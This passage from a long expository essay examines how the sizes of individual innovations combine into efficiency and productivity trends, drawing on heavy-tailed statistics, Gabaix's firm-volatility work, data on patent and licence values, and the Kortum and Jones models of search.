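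An index below 1 could describe log gains only over a limited range of sizes. If the running example keeps its smallest gain of 0.0167 but has α = 0.8, the median largest gain in ten years is about 20, which means a single innovation that multiplies efficiency by 400 million. It is hard to think of a technology that could improve that much even once, let alone regularly.

### Why large firms do not average out

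Economists encountered the problem of slow averaging when they asked why national output fluctuates. An economy has millions of firms, each with its own strikes, product launches and management errors. If these shocks are independent, they should cancel out, so economists usually concluded that recessions must have causes that affect all firms together, such as oil prices or interest rates.

Gabaix reports that the largest American firms have a yearly volatility of about 12 per cent, measured as the standard deviation of growth in sales per employee. With a million equal firms, the volatility of the whole economy would be 12 per cent divided by 1,000, or 0.012 per cent a year. Actual fluctuations are around 1 per cent.

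Firms are far from equal, however. He takes from the economist Robert Axtell an estimate, based on American census data, that firm sizes follow a power law with an index of 1.059, give or take 0.054. An index of exactly 1 is known as Zipf's law. If every firm has volatility σ, the economy's volatility is σ times

$$h = \sqrt{\sum_i \left(\frac{\text{sales of firm } i}{\text{GDP}}\right)^2}$$

*h* is the square root of a sum of squared shares, the same measure of concentration as above. The relative wobble of a total log gain has the same form, with the sizes of innovations in place of sales. Gabaix proves that when the index α is between 1 and 2, *h* falls with the number of firms *N* as *N*^(1/α − 1). Under Zipf's law, where α = 1, it falls only as 1/ln *N*. When α exceeds 2, *h* follows the square-root rule and falls as 1/√*N*.

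The 2009 working-paper version, Gabaix (2009), explains the exponent without calculus by comparing two countries whose firms come from the same distribution. The second country has twice as many firms. Under Zipf's law, its largest firms are on average twice as large as those of the first. Its economy is also twice as large, so these firms have the same share of it, and the bigger country gets no extra diversification. With an index of 1.5, its largest firms are only about 1.6 times as large, so their share falls to 79% of the share in the first country. If all firms were the same size, each firm's share would halve.

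In simulations of a million firms under Zipf's law, Gabaix finds a median *h* of 12 per cent, the same as for about 70 equal firms. The economy's volatility is then 1.4 per cent a year, more than a hundred times what it would be with a million equal firms. The measured *h* for the United States in 2008 was lower, at 5.3 per cent, which gives a volatility of 0.63 per cent in total factor productivity, the output an economy obtains from a given quantity of labour and capital. After he allows for how labour and capital respond to productivity, GDP volatility is 1.7 per cent. For the average country in his data, with an *h* of 22 per cent, GDP volatility would be 6.8 per cent.

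Gabaix then finds that the idiosyncratic shocks of the 100 largest American firms, meaning their productivity growth minus an average, account for about one third of the variation in GDP growth between 1952 and 2008. In 1970 General Motors had a ten-week strike, and its sales, which had been 2.5 per cent of GDP, fell by 31 per cent. He calculates a direct loss of 0.49 per cent of GDP, in a year when growth was 3 percentage points below its average. He calls the evidence provisional because a large firm's bad year may be a symptom of trouble in its industry rather than the cause, and his controls for this are imperfect.

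Arata attributes the slow averaging of firm-level shocks to the single largest firm. Under Zipf's law, squared firm sizes have a tail index of 0.5, and the largest firm accounts on average for at least half of the variance from these shocks. He uses data for Japan, where Toyota's sales were 12.2 trillion yen and 96.8 per cent of firms sold less than 1 billion yen, to confirm that the shocks contribute materially to the variance of GDP. He calculates that they do not produce deep recessions, because a very large fall in output would need a very large shock to the largest firm, and he assumes that shocks have thin, exponential tails.

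An economy of firms therefore differs from a sum of innovations in where the heavy tail lies. The weights on firms are heavy-tailed but known in advance, and the random shocks they multiply are modest. In a sum of log gains, the random gains themselves are heavy-tailed. An economist who knows which firms are large can tell where trouble could come from, but a list of past innovations doesn't include a very large one that hasn't happened yet.

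### Finite variance without quick averaging

According to Gabaix, very little in his results would change if firm sizes followed a lognormal distribution with a high enough variance. A quantity is lognormal when its logarithm is normally distributed. All its moments, including the variance, are finite, so it counts as thin-tailed by the α criterion, but in practice it can vary more wildly than a power law.

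Let *s* be the standard deviation of the logarithm of a gain's size. For a lognormal, E[*X*²] is *e*^(*s*²) times the square of E[*X*], and the finite-variance formula for a random number of gains gives

$$\text{relative wobble} = \sqrt{\frac{e^{s^2}}{\lambda t}}$$

Setting this to 10 per cent gives the number of innovations a record needs. Exponential sizes need 200.

| Log-standard deviation *s* | Innovations for a 10 per cent wobble | Years at 20 a year |
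|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 | 14 |
| 1.5 | 950 | 47 |
| 2 | 5,500 | 270 |
| 3 | 810,000 | 41,000 |

An *s* of 2 means that a gain one standard deviation above the median is 7.4 times the median. If the average is still 0.05, the median gain is 0.0068, so half of all innovations improve efficiency by less than 0.7 per cent. The median *largest* gain in ten years is a log gain of 1.5, which multiplies efficiency by 4.5. That log gain is twice the typical largest one in the Pareto field with α = 1.5, even though this field has finite variance and the Pareto field's variance is infinite.

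A lognormal tail gets steeper farther out, but slowly. At the size that one gain in 200 exceeds, the chance of exceeding *x* falls about as fast as under a power law with α of 1.4. The matching α reaches 2 only at the size that one gain in 12,000 exceeds. At 20 innovations a year, 12,000 gains take 600 years, and until then the largest gains grow roughly as they would under a power law with infinite variance. A few hundred innovations are too few to tell whether the tail is lognormal or a power law, and for most purposes the difference hardly matters.

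When gains follow a power law with α between 2 and 4, their total averages out at the normal square-root rate, but their inequality, E[*X*²]/E[*X*]², is hard to measure because the squared gains have an index below 2. *Asymptotic analysis for the ratio of the random sum of squares* derives how fast the estimate settles for a random number of gains. At α = 3 the error shrinks as the cube root of the length of the record, so ten times the accuracy takes a record a thousand times as long. The trend is smooth and its future fluctuations are finite, but an analyst working from past gains will probably underestimate them.

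### Tails with a maximum

In the lognormal example above with *s* = 2, half of E[*X*²] comes from gains larger than about 20. Such gains arrive once in some 30,000 innovations, and each would multiply efficiency by several hundred million. They are most of the reason that field needs 5,500 innovations, but they presumably cannot happen, because a method wastes only a limited amount of its input and no innovation can save more than that.

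So a realistic heavy tail has a maximum gain. Physicists call a sum of such gains a truncated Lévy flight. The maximum makes the variance finite, so the square-root rule eventually holds. The table shows the Pareto field with α = 1.5 under different maxima, each of which removes all larger gains and leaves the relative frequencies of the rest unchanged.

| Largest possible improvement | Ten-year total | Relative wobble | Innovations for a 10 per cent wobble | Innovations before the limit matters |
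|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8.5 ± 0.95 | 11% | 250 | 270 |
| 10-fold | 9.2 ± 1.3 | 15% | 430 | 1,600 |
| 100-fold | 9.4 ± 1.6 | 17% | 590 | 4,600 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 9.7 ± 2.2 | 22% | 990 | 24,000 |
| None | 10 ± infinite | – | – | – |

If no single innovation could multiply efficiency by more than 100, the ten-year total would vary by only 17 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for exponential sizes. The variance is infinite only if gains can be arbitrarily large, and in a field with 20 innovations a year the practical difference between α = 1.5 and a thin tail is smaller than infinite variance might lead one to expect. The limit would matter more if α were closer to 1.

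The last column gives the number of innovations at which an unlimited Pareto field would typically produce a gain beyond the limit. In shorter records, most fields have not yet had a gain near the limit. Their largest gains still grow as *n*^(1/α), and their typical fluctuations follow the slow rule with exponent 1/α − 1. The standard deviation follows the square-root rule from the start, but in a short record it mostly reflects large gains that have not happened yet. With a 10-fold limit, the slow phase lasts 1,600 innovations, or about 80 years at 20 a year.

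This makes the limit hard to detect. The largest gain in a 30-year record of 600 innovations is typically about 1.5, a 4.6-fold improvement, whether the maximum possible gain is 100-fold or unlimited. Only knowledge of the technology, such as a theoretical minimum for the energy or the number of operations a task requires, could show where the tail ends.

### Do productivity gains have such tails?

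Heavy tails appear in productivity data. Gaffeo (2008), in *Lévy-Stable Productivity Shocks*, studied growth rates of total factor productivity in narrowly defined American industries. Business cycle models usually assume that these technological shocks are normal, but he found that they are not and that a stable law describes them better. Yang, Heinrich and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring productivity dispersion*, report that his estimated index was below 2, which implies infinite variance, and that the result held when he repeated the analysis for a larger set of countries.

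Growth rates are close to changes in logarithms, so yearly industry productivity growth is fairly direct evidence about log gains. Each figure is already a sum, since an industry's productivity reflects many firms and many changes of method. If those changes were numerous and independent and had finite variance, the industry totals should have moved towards a normal distribution. But yearly productivity falls as well as rises, and it responds to swings in demand and errors in measuring capital, so some of the extreme values will have nothing to do with innovation. Inferring an infinite variance also requires extrapolating beyond the sizes observed, and a truncated or lognormal tail could look much the same in the data.

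Yang and colleagues had a much larger sample, about 9 million European firms from 2006 to 2015. They measured labour productivity, the value a firm adds per employee, and fitted stable laws to its level and to its yearly change. The index α was below 2 in every sample, and 1.3 for the combined data of France, Italy, Germany and Spain. They also tested for infinite variance by drawing 20,000 random subsamples of each size and calculating the standard deviation of each. The standard deviation kept rising as the subsamples grew, at about the rate of *N*^(1/α − 1/2) that theory predicts, whereas with finite variance it should settle down. At α = 1.3, a sample a thousand times larger has a standard deviation about six times larger.

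Those results are for productivity in euros. When Yang and colleagues took logarithms, a different distribution with thinner tails fitted better than the stable law. This is what one should expect, and it matters for every list of innovations. Suppose the *factor* *F* by which an innovation multiplies efficiency follows a power law with index *k*. The chance that its logarithm exceeds *y* is then

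$$P(\ln F > y) = P(F > e^y) = e^{-ky}$$

which is an exponential distribution. The thin-tailed version of the running example, with its average log gain of 0.05, is at the same time a field whose factors follow a power law with an index of 20. Even an index of 1, at which the average factor is infinite, would give exponential log gains with an average of 1.0. They would be large, but twenty of them would still add up to a total with a relative wobble of about 32 per cent, exactly as in a year of the thin-tailed field. Log gains have a power-law tail only when the factors have a tail heavier than any power law.

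## How do single gains combine into one measure?

Economists have measured the inequality of innovations for decades, but mostly in money, such as the value of a patent, the royalties from a licence or the profits from a drug. The tails they find are heavier than seems plausible for log gains. Heavier tails in money are compatible with lighter tails in log gains because money values add up, while efficiency gains multiply. When a new method makes an older one obsolete, their gains neither add nor multiply.

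### Sums of money

*Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation* (Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies, 2000) compares eight sets of data. Two cover German patents applied for in 1977, one on German inventions and one on American inventions. The owners of these patents thought them valuable enough to pay DM 16,075 in fees to keep them in force until 1995. The other sets cover university licences, venture capital investments in start-ups, high-technology companies that had recently gone public, and new drugs.

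For each set they plotted the number of cases worth at least *V* against *V*, with logarithmic scales on both axes. A power law appears there as a straight line with slope −α. The full plots were curved, but the most valuable quarter of the cases often lay close to a line, and the slope of that line gives the tail index in the table. The last column uses the rule that a typical total of *n* cases grows as *n*^(1/α) when α is below 1.

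| Data | Cases | Share of value in the top tenth | Tail index α | Typical total when the number of cases doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German patents | 772 | 88% | 0.87 | × 2.2 |
| American inventions with German patents | 222 | 81–85% | 0.43 | × 5.0 |
| Harvard licences | 118 | 84% | 0.71 | × 2.7 |
| Licences of six universities, by year | 350–466 | 92–93% | 0.61–0.65 | × 2.9–3.1 |
| Start-ups, two samples | 383 and 670 | 62% and 59% | 0.97 and 0.90 | × 2.0 and × 2.2 |
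| Companies after going public | 110 | 62% | 0.82 | × 2.3 |
| Drugs of the 1970s | 98 | 55% | 1.22 | × 2.0 |
| Drugs of 1980–84 | 66 | 48% | 1.36 | × 2.0 |

With an α of 0.71, a licensing office with ten times as many licences typically earns about 26 times as much, so its average licence looks 2.6 times as valuable. Only the drugs have an α above 1, so only their average settles as the portfolio grows. Even so, doubling a drug portfolio reduces its relative variability by just 12 to 17 per cent, compared with 29 per cent under finite variance. Scherer and Harhoff (2000) concluded in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* that a public programme needs many projects, and that nobody should condemn it for having many failures. They also warned that even a large number of projects leaves substantial variability that no portfolio can remove.

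The public companies show how much a single case can matter. Scherer and colleagues imagined an investor who put $1,000 into each of 110 of them. By the end of 1995 the portfolio was worth $534,580, about 7 per cent more than the same money in the NASDAQ stock index. Adobe, Concord Computing and Amgen accounted for 39 per cent of that value. The original search for companies had missed Microsoft, in which $1,000 would have grown to $129,958. Including it would have raised the portfolio's value by 24 per cent and its lead over the index to about 31 per cent.

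Silverberg and Verspagen (2004), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, reached similar tail indices by another method. For most of their data they used the Hill estimator, which takes every value above a threshold, averages the logarithms of the ratios to that threshold, and inverts the average. The tail index α was around 0.7 for the financial returns to patents, with a range of about 0.6 to 1 in the journal version, and between 3 and 5 for citations from later patents. So patents can have a tail without a finite mean when measured by financial returns, and a tail with finite variance when measured by citations.

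Scherer and colleagues found that a lognormal usually fits best. Silverberg and Verspagen accept that the distributions look lognormal overall but argue that the tails are fatter, so the variance and perhaps the mean may not exist. The disagreement is hard to settle with samples this small (the tail estimates for drugs rest on 23 and 17 cases), and for a few hundred patents it makes as little practical difference as it did for log gains.

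### Why money has the heavier tail

The money an innovation earns depends on the size of the market as well as on the technical improvement. A method that cuts costs by 5 per cent saves $50 million a year in an industry with costs of $1 billion and $50,000 in one with costs of $1 million. The log gain is 0.05 in both cases. If market sizes are very unequal, the money values will be too, even when every technical improvement is the same size.

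Scherer and colleagues have some evidence that this is a large part of the explanation. In one simulation, 156 firms each passed through three stages: technical success, commercialisation and financial success. The average probabilities (0.57, 0.65 and 0.74) came from a survey of research projects in 16 corporations. Every firm had the same profit potential, which the simulation multiplied by the firm's three probabilities. The top tenth of firms earned only 24 per cent of the profits, far below any figure in the table.

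They then built a richer model with rival firms, first-mover advantages, price competition and obsolescence, and ran it in 20 variants. The size of the profit potential explained more of the variation in profits than any other factor. The results came close to the inequality in the drug data only in variants where profit potentials were unequal and the number of competing firms did not depend on them. No variant matched the concentration they had found in patents.

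Accumulated luck also produces heavy tails in company values. In another simulation, 100 companies began at $1,000 each, and every month each company's value changed by an average of 1.03 per cent with a standard deviation of 18.6 per cent, roughly matching real high-technology shares. The top 25 companies had an α of 2.29 after two years and 1.00 after ten. By then the top ten companies held 67 per cent of the total value, and the fiftieth-ranked company had shrunk to $459, although the expected value of a company was about $3,400.

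In this simulation, each company's value is the product of 120 modest monthly factors, none of them heavy-tailed. The logarithm of that value is a sum of 120 modest terms, so it comes out close to normal, as the central limit theorem predicts. Large variation appears when the companies' values are added in dollars. Given the simulation's two parameters, a portfolio of 100 such companies has a standard deviation of 73 per cent of its expected value, and reducing this to 10 per cent would take about 5,400 companies.

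An efficiency trend on a logarithmic scale is more like one of these companies than like the portfolio, because its steps multiply over time rather than add up in dollars. So the low values of α for patents and start-ups give no direct reason to expect a jagged efficiency curve.

### How heavy would the tail of log gains have to be?

Because a power law in the factors becomes an exponential distribution in the log gains, even the index of 0.7 that Silverberg and Verspagen found for patent returns would leave the trend steady if it applied to factors. For the log gains themselves to follow a power law with α = 1.5, very large factors have to be surprisingly common. The logarithm of 100 is twice the logarithm of 10, so

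$$\frac{P(F > 100)}{P(F > 10)} = \left(\frac{\ln 100}{\ln 10}\right)^{-1.5} = 2^{-1.5} \approx \frac{1}{2.8}$$

A hundredfold gain is then only about 2.8 times rarer than a tenfold one, and each further squaring of the factor makes a gain about another 2.8 times rarer. The table shows this for the running example with 20 innovations a year and compares it with a field where tenfold gains are equally common but the factors follow a power law with an index of 1.

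| Gain of at least | Log gains with α = 1.5 | Factors with an index of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | once in 81 years | once in 81 years |
| 100-fold | once in 230 years | once in 810 years |
| 10,000-fold | once in 650 years | once in 81,000 years |
| 100,000,000-fold | once in 1,800 years | once in 810 million years |

The lower rows of the middle column look implausible. A 10,000-fold gain requires that the old method used at least 10,000 times more input than necessary, even after earlier innovations had improved it. It is also odd for a 100-million-fold gain to be only eight times rarer than a hundredfold one. The upper rows are harder to dismiss, because it is conceivable that hundredfold gains are about three times rarer than tenfold ones in a field where some methods are very wasteful.

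Huge improvement factors are most plausible for algorithms, because the waste in a poor algorithm can grow with the size of the problem. Sorting a list by comparing every item with every other takes about 500,000 comparisons for a thousand items and 500 billion for a million. Merge sort, which repeatedly combines short sorted lists into longer ones, needs roughly 10,000 and 20 million, so the gain is about 50-fold for a thousand items and 25,000-fold for a million.

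Even these gains need not have a power-law tail in logs. The factor grows nearly in proportion to the length of the list. If the lengths of the lists people sort follow a power law, the factors nearly do too, and the log gains are again close to exponential.

A power law in problem sizes does carry over to log gains when the old method's running time grows exponentially with problem size and the new method's does not, because the log gain is then roughly proportional to the size. For example, the textbook expansion of the determinant of a 20-by-20 table of numbers has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms, while the standard method of elimination needs fewer than 3,000 multiplications. But nobody was running the expansion at that size, so this gain doesn't appear in any record of the computation people actually used, which is what an efficiency trend describes.

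### The ceiling on partial improvements

Most innovations improve one part of a process and leave the rest alone, and this limits their effect. Suppose a component accounts for a share *s* of the total cost and an innovation makes it *b* times cheaper. The new cost is 1 − *s* + *s*/*b* of the old, so efficiency rises by

$$F = \frac{1}{1 - s + s/b} < \frac{1}{1-s}$$

The log gain stays below −ln(1 − *s*) however large *b* becomes. If the component's share is 30 per cent, making it ten times cheaper raises overall efficiency 1.37-fold, and making it free raises overall efficiency 1.43-fold.

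| Cost share of the component | Largest possible factor | Largest possible log gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 0.11 |
| 30% | 1.43 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 10 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 100 | 4.6 |

The average innovation in the running example has a log gain of 0.05, equivalent to eliminating a component that makes up 5 per cent of the cost. The typical largest gain in ten years under the Pareto distribution with α = 1.5 was 0.73, which would require eliminating a component that makes up more than half of the cost. If a process divides its cost evenly among 20 parts, no improvement to a single part can yield a log gain above about 0.05, whatever the distribution of *b*. Even if an inventor made one of those parts a million times cheaper, the aggregate curve would show a step of only 5 per cent.

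Some components have large cost shares, so the ceiling allows large gains, but it affects how quickly their probability falls with size. Suppose every innovation eliminates its component entirely and the component's share *s* is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, an assumption that strongly favours large gains. The log gain exceeds *x* when *s* exceeds 1 − *e*^(−*x*), which has probability *e*^(−*x*), so log gains are exponential with an average of 1. If they instead followed a power law with α = 1.5, innovations that leave at most 1 per cent of the old cost would be only 2.8 times rarer than those that leave at most 10 per cent. With evenly spread shares, they are ten times rarer.

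Shares also change as work proceeds. If two components each account for 30 per cent of the cost, eliminating the first reduces the total cost by a factor of 1.43. The second then accounts for 43 per cent of what remains, so eliminating it gives a further factor of 1.75. The combined factor is 2.5 in either order. The log gain of an improvement therefore depends partly on when it is made, and a component that resists improvement for a long time may yield a larger gain at the end than it would have at the start.

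The ceiling applies to savings within a component. An innovation that uses almost no resources itself may reduce the work of all the other components. In AI training, for example, the rule that sets the step size takes up a negligible part of the arithmetic, but a better rule may reach the same performance in fewer steps and so reduce the total computation. Replacing the entire method also avoids this ceiling. Savings can then be as large as the gap between the input the old method uses and the least input the task could need.

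This suggests a field with two kinds of innovation. Suppose 99 in 100 are partial improvements, with exponentially distributed log gains averaging 0.03, and one in 100 replaces the whole method, with exponentially distributed log gains averaging 2, or a factor of 7.4. With 20 innovations a year, the slope is still about 1.0. A replacement occurs every five years on average, and replacements account for 40 per cent of progress. Tenfold gains occur about once in 16 years and hundredfold gains once in 50, a ratio of 3.2, close to the ratio for α = 1.5.

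No power law is involved, and the distribution differs from one only at larger gains, where a 10,000-fold gain is ten times rarer than a hundredfold one instead of 2.8 times rarer. The ten-year total has a finite standard deviation, but it is large, at 4 against an average of 10. A small number of whole-method replacements can therefore make a trend rough even without a power-law tail.

### When only the best counts

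Many innovations replace earlier ones, whereas we have assumed so far that every gain is permanent. A factory uses one furnace design at a time, so a better design replaces the old one and every improvement that applied only to it. Efficiency is then that of the best design so far, and it rises only when a new design beats it.

Muth (1986), in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, used this idea to explain why unit costs often follow a power law, falling by about the same percentage with each doubling of cumulative output. He assumed that manufacturers search at random within a fixed population of techniques. Such a search produces the power law, as well as irregular improvements, a slow start and an eventual end to cost reduction, all of which he counted in the theory's favour.

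Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, developed the theory for a whole economy. Every idea for making a product is a random draw from a distribution of qualities, and an idea is useful, and patentable, only if it beats all previous ideas for that product. Since any ordering of the draws is equally likely, the *K*-th idea is the best so far with probability 1/*K*, whatever the distribution. The expected number of records among *K* ideas is

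$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{K} \approx \ln K + 0.58$$

A thousand ideas yield about 7.5 records and a million yield about 14.4. If the number of ideas per year is constant, records become ever rarer. To keep them coming at a steady rate, the cumulative number *K* has to grow exponentially. When it grows at rate γ, γ*K* new ideas arrive per year and each is a record with probability 1/*K*, so records arrive at an average rate of

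$$\gamma K \times \frac{1}{K} = \gamma$$

The size of the improvements depends on the distribution. Let the quality of a draw follow a Pareto distribution with tail index α, so that it exceeds *x* with probability *x*^(−α). (Here α describes the quality of the draws and not the log gains.) If the best quality so far is *z*, the chance that a record beats it by at least a factor *y* is

$$\frac{P(q > zy)}{P(q > z)} = \frac{(zy)^{-\alpha}}{z^{-\alpha}} = y^{-\alpha}$$

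The *z* cancels, so the factor has the same distribution however advanced the product already is. Its logarithm is exponentially distributed with mean 1/α. Log quality therefore grows at an average rate of γ/α, the rate of records times their average size. Kortum also proved the converse. If the proportional improvement does not depend on the current state of the art, the probability of exceeding *xy* must equal the product of the probabilities of exceeding *x* and *y*, and only the Pareto distribution satisfies this.

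*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum 1997) seeks to explain why American research employment rose sharply while domestic patents showed little trend and productivity kept growing. In its model, productivity growth is proportional to the growth of the research stock, so steady productivity growth requires more researchers each year. The size of the steps is less certain. Econometric estimates of what Kortum interprets as 1/α are generally below 0.1, which implies that the average record improves productivity by less than about 10 per cent. With parameters chosen to match such estimates, industrial research accounts for only 10 to 20 per cent of measured productivity growth in the model.

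### One product and many

The aggregate in this model is perfectly smooth because Kortum assumes a continuum of infinitely many products, over which the randomness averages out. Growth in a single product is uneven. If γ = 0.04 and α = 2, the aggregate grows by 2 per cent a year, but each product has a record only once in 25 years on average and has none in two decades out of three. The average log gain from a record is 0.5, a factor of 1.65.

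It takes about 450 independent products to reduce the relative fluctuation in their average ten-year log gain to 10 per cent, and about 5,000 to do the same for the one-year average. This is the same averaging as in the compound Poisson process, but across products instead of successive innovations in one product. It works for a national productivity index but does not help someone tracking the efficiency of a single technology.

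Over long periods, however, a single product does something that the compound Poisson process cannot do. A result from Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, makes this easy to see. Let *Z* be the best of *K* draws and let F̄(*x*) be the chance that one draw exceeds *x*. As *K* grows, whatever the continuous distribution,

$$K\,\bar F(Z) \to \varepsilon$$

where ε is an exponential random variable with an average of 1. In words, the chance that the next draw beats the current best is about 1/*K*, up to some luck that doesn't grow or shrink with time. For Pareto draws, F̄(*Z*) = *Z*^(−α), and so

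$$\ln Z = \frac{\ln K - \ln \varepsilon}{\alpha}$$

The first part rises in a straight line when *K* grows exponentially. The second part is the deviation from that line, and its standard deviation is 1.28/α at every date, or 0.64 when α = 2. If the same jumps arrived independently of the past, as in a compound Poisson process, the standard deviation would be 1.4 after a century and 4.5 after a millennium.

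A lucky record makes later records harder to set. The chance that a draw exceeds *z* falls as *z*^(−2), so when a product's best technique is twice as good as the trend, each attempt is a quarter as likely to improve on it as on a technique at the trend. The product then tends to stay at that level until the number of attempts catches up. An unlucky product has a low bar to beat and recovers quickly. A search through a fixed set of possibilities therefore returns to a line that depends only on the number of attempts, whereas a plain sum of innovations does not.

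How far this applies depends on whether the set of possibilities is really fixed. *Innovation as a search process*, a lecture note on the Kortum model, points out that with a constant number of researchers the frequency of innovations falls to zero, because people keep searching "through the same old distribution" while the state of the art improves. Its modified version sets the lowest quality researchers can draw at a fixed fraction χ of the current best. If *n* researchers each make λ discoveries a year, improvements then arrive at a constant rate of *n*λχ^α.

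This modification restores steady growth without a growing research force. It also makes the jumps independent of the past, so the process is again exactly a compound Poisson process with exponential log gains, and the effects of luck are permanent. The two versions have the same jagged steps and behave similarly in the short run, but they differ a great deal over a long enough record. After an unusually large jump, the fixed version predicts a lull, while the modified version predicts that growth continues as usual.

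Neither fits all the evidence on records, which cluster far more in Yin and Wang's data than they would if draws were independent. People who attempt a task evidently learn from one another, which independent draws don't capture.

### Combinations from thin tails

Kortum's model requires ideas to come from a distribution with a power-law tail, but it doesn't explain why they would. Jones finds this assumption "slightly uncomfortable" and shows that a different assumption about the number of draws makes it unnecessary. In his model, an idea is a recipe that combines ingredients. Each of *N* ingredients can be in or out, so there are 2^*N* recipes, and each new ingredient doubles the number. New recipes can also serve as ingredients.

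Suppose the qualities of recipes follow an exponential distribution, F̄(*x*) = *e*^(−θ*x*). Setting *K* e^(−θ*Z*) equal to ε gives

$$Z = \frac{\ln K - \ln\varepsilon}{\theta}$$

The best quality, *Z*, grows with the logarithm of the number of draws, *K*. If *K* grows exponentially, *Z* rises by the same absolute amount each year, so its percentage growth falls toward zero. If instead *K* = 2^*N*, where *N* is the number of ingredients, then ln *K* is 0.69 × *N*. Exponential growth in *N* makes *Z* grow exponentially at the same rate, even with a thin tail.

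The same theorem gives the result for other distributions. The last column shows how many draws are necessary for steady exponential growth.

| Distribution of quality | The best of *K* draws grows roughly as | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|
| Power law in the logarithm, α = 1 | *e*^*K* | A constant number a year |
| Pareto | *K*^(1/α) | Exponential growth |
| Lognormal | *e*^√(ln *K*) | Faster than exponential, slower than combinatorial |
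| Exponential | ln *K* | Combinatorial growth |
| Normal | √(ln *K*) | Combinatorial growth |
| Gompertz, a model of human lifespans | ln ln *K* | Faster than combinatorial |

Only the first row has a power-law tail in log quality, and Jones presents it as an illustration of his technique, not as a realistic model of growth. With α = 1, the shocks to growth are so heavy-tailed that they have no mean. The tail in log quality would also imply a Pareto tail in the logarithm of firms' productivity, and therefore much more inequality in firm sizes than economists observe. This is evidence against such tails, but it doesn't strictly rule out heavy-tailed log gains in a sum, because it concerns levels of quality within a record model.

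Jones's combinatorial case with thin tails differs from Kortum's in step size. A record drawn from an exponential tail exceeds the previous best by 1/θ on average, however high that best is, so the percentage improvement shrinks as quality rises, while records become more frequent. With growth of 2 per cent a year, the formulas give the following pattern for a single product.

| Ingredients *N* | Records per year | Average log gain per record | Typical deviation from trend |
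|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 18% |
| 100 | 1.4 | 0.014 | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 14 | 0.0014 | 0.2% |

The slope is the same in each row, but the curve changes from distinct steps to a nearly straight line. Unlike Kortum's economy, this one doesn't need many products to look smooth, because a single mature technology has enough small records.

The two models therefore predict different trends in the number of useful ideas. Kortum's implies a constant flow of large ones, say 40,000 in 1915 and again in 1950 and 1985, while Jones's implies a rapidly rising flow of small ones. Jones reports that annual patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have all risen substantially, which supports his version. But the patent trend depends on which patents are counted. Kortum deliberately left out foreign inventions and acknowledges that total patents granted in the United States would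 show a distinct upward trend. Patents could also rise because firms patent a larger fraction of their inventions.

Testing the recipes is a harder problem. Jones assumes that when researchers add an ingredient, they learn the quality of every recipe it makes possible. But 100 ingredients make about 10³⁰ recipes, far too many to try one at a time. The economist George Akerlof is said to have remarked that most combinations must be like chicken ice cream. The model works only if researchers can dismiss almost all recipes without a trial, so the recipes they have tried must teach them something about the ones they haven't.

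The assumption that every draw is independent does not always hold. Cunningham's draft post on search and innovation, *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, classifies search problems by how much one trial reveals about others. On a random landscape, where he places Muth's model, a trial reveals nothing about the next one, and intelligence is useful only for remembering what people have already tried. His example is plant breeding by selection. On a regular landscape, such as protein folding, the results share a hidden structure, and someone who understands it can predict many untried cases at once. Such a discovery improves a whole group of later draws together, so their gains are not independent.

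## What if innovations depend on one another?

In a compound Poisson process, innovations occur independently of one another. But inventors read each other's work and crowd into a field after a success, so one innovation can make the next more likely. It can also make the next less likely, if it uses up an easy gain or satisfies the demand for a better method.

Suppose the sizes of the gains stay independent and only their timing is not. The total log gain *S* from a random number *N* of innovations then has variance

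$$\mathrm{Var}[S] = E[N]\,\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(N)\,E[X]^2$$

For independent arrivals Var(*N*) equals E[*N*], which gives back the earlier formula. Dependence between arrivals changes only Var(*N*). If *N* with a subscript is the number of innovations in one year,

$$\mathrm{Var}(N) = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}(N_i) + 2\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Cov}(N_i, N_j)$$

Two years have positive covariance if one tends to be busy when the other is. A ten-year record contains 45 pairs of years and a hundred-year record contains 4,950, so the number of pairs grows about as fast as the square of the expected total. If every pair has the same positive covariance, the relative wobble levels off above zero, however long the record gets. If only neighbouring years have positive covariance, the number of pairs that matter grows from 9 to 99, and the relative wobble keeps falling at the usual square-root rate from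 a higher starting point.

The table applies this to the running example with exponential sizes.

| Arrivals | Relative wobble, 10 years | Relative wobble, 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 3.2% |
| In groups of five | 17% | 5.5% |
| Pace varies by 25%, with a new pace each decade | 27% | 8.5% |
| Pace varies by 25%, with one pace for the whole record | 27% | 25% |
| Exactly 20 every year | 7.1% | 2.2% |
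| Effort makes up half of any shortfall within a year | 3.7% | 0.4% |

A pace that lasts for the whole record makes the total hard to predict but doesn't make the curve rougher. Each field's line is just as straight, with a higher or lower slope, so the 25 per cent appears only when someone compares fields or forecasts one field from the experience of others. A pace that changes every decade bends the line.

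The last two rows involve negative dependence. Perfectly regular arrivals remove only half of the variance, because the sizes still vary. Much more smoothing is possible if effort responds to the total, for example if a laboratory hires more people when it falls behind schedule and lets its budget shrink when it is ahead. The formula doesn't cover this case, because the timing now depends on the sizes of earlier gains. The distance from the planned line then levels off at about 0.37, while for independent gains it reaches 1.0 after ten years and 3.2 after a hundred. Such a field would look smoother than its number of innovations could explain.

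Economists have argued over whether major inventions cluster, as a theory of long economic waves associated with Joseph Schumpeter requires. *Breaking the waves* builds a new yearly series of basic innovations, tests several precise definitions of clustering, and finds support only for the weakest, that the yearly counts vary more than a Poisson process would produce. de Groot and Franses (2005), in *Cycles in basic innovations*, fitted a Poisson model with a cyclical rate to yearly counts from 1764 to 1976. Their results suggest cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. The series covers only about three and a half of the longest cycles, and a combination of five cycles can fit a good deal of irregular clustering. So the clustering is probably real, but it is much less clear that it is periodic.

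### Forecast errors as a test

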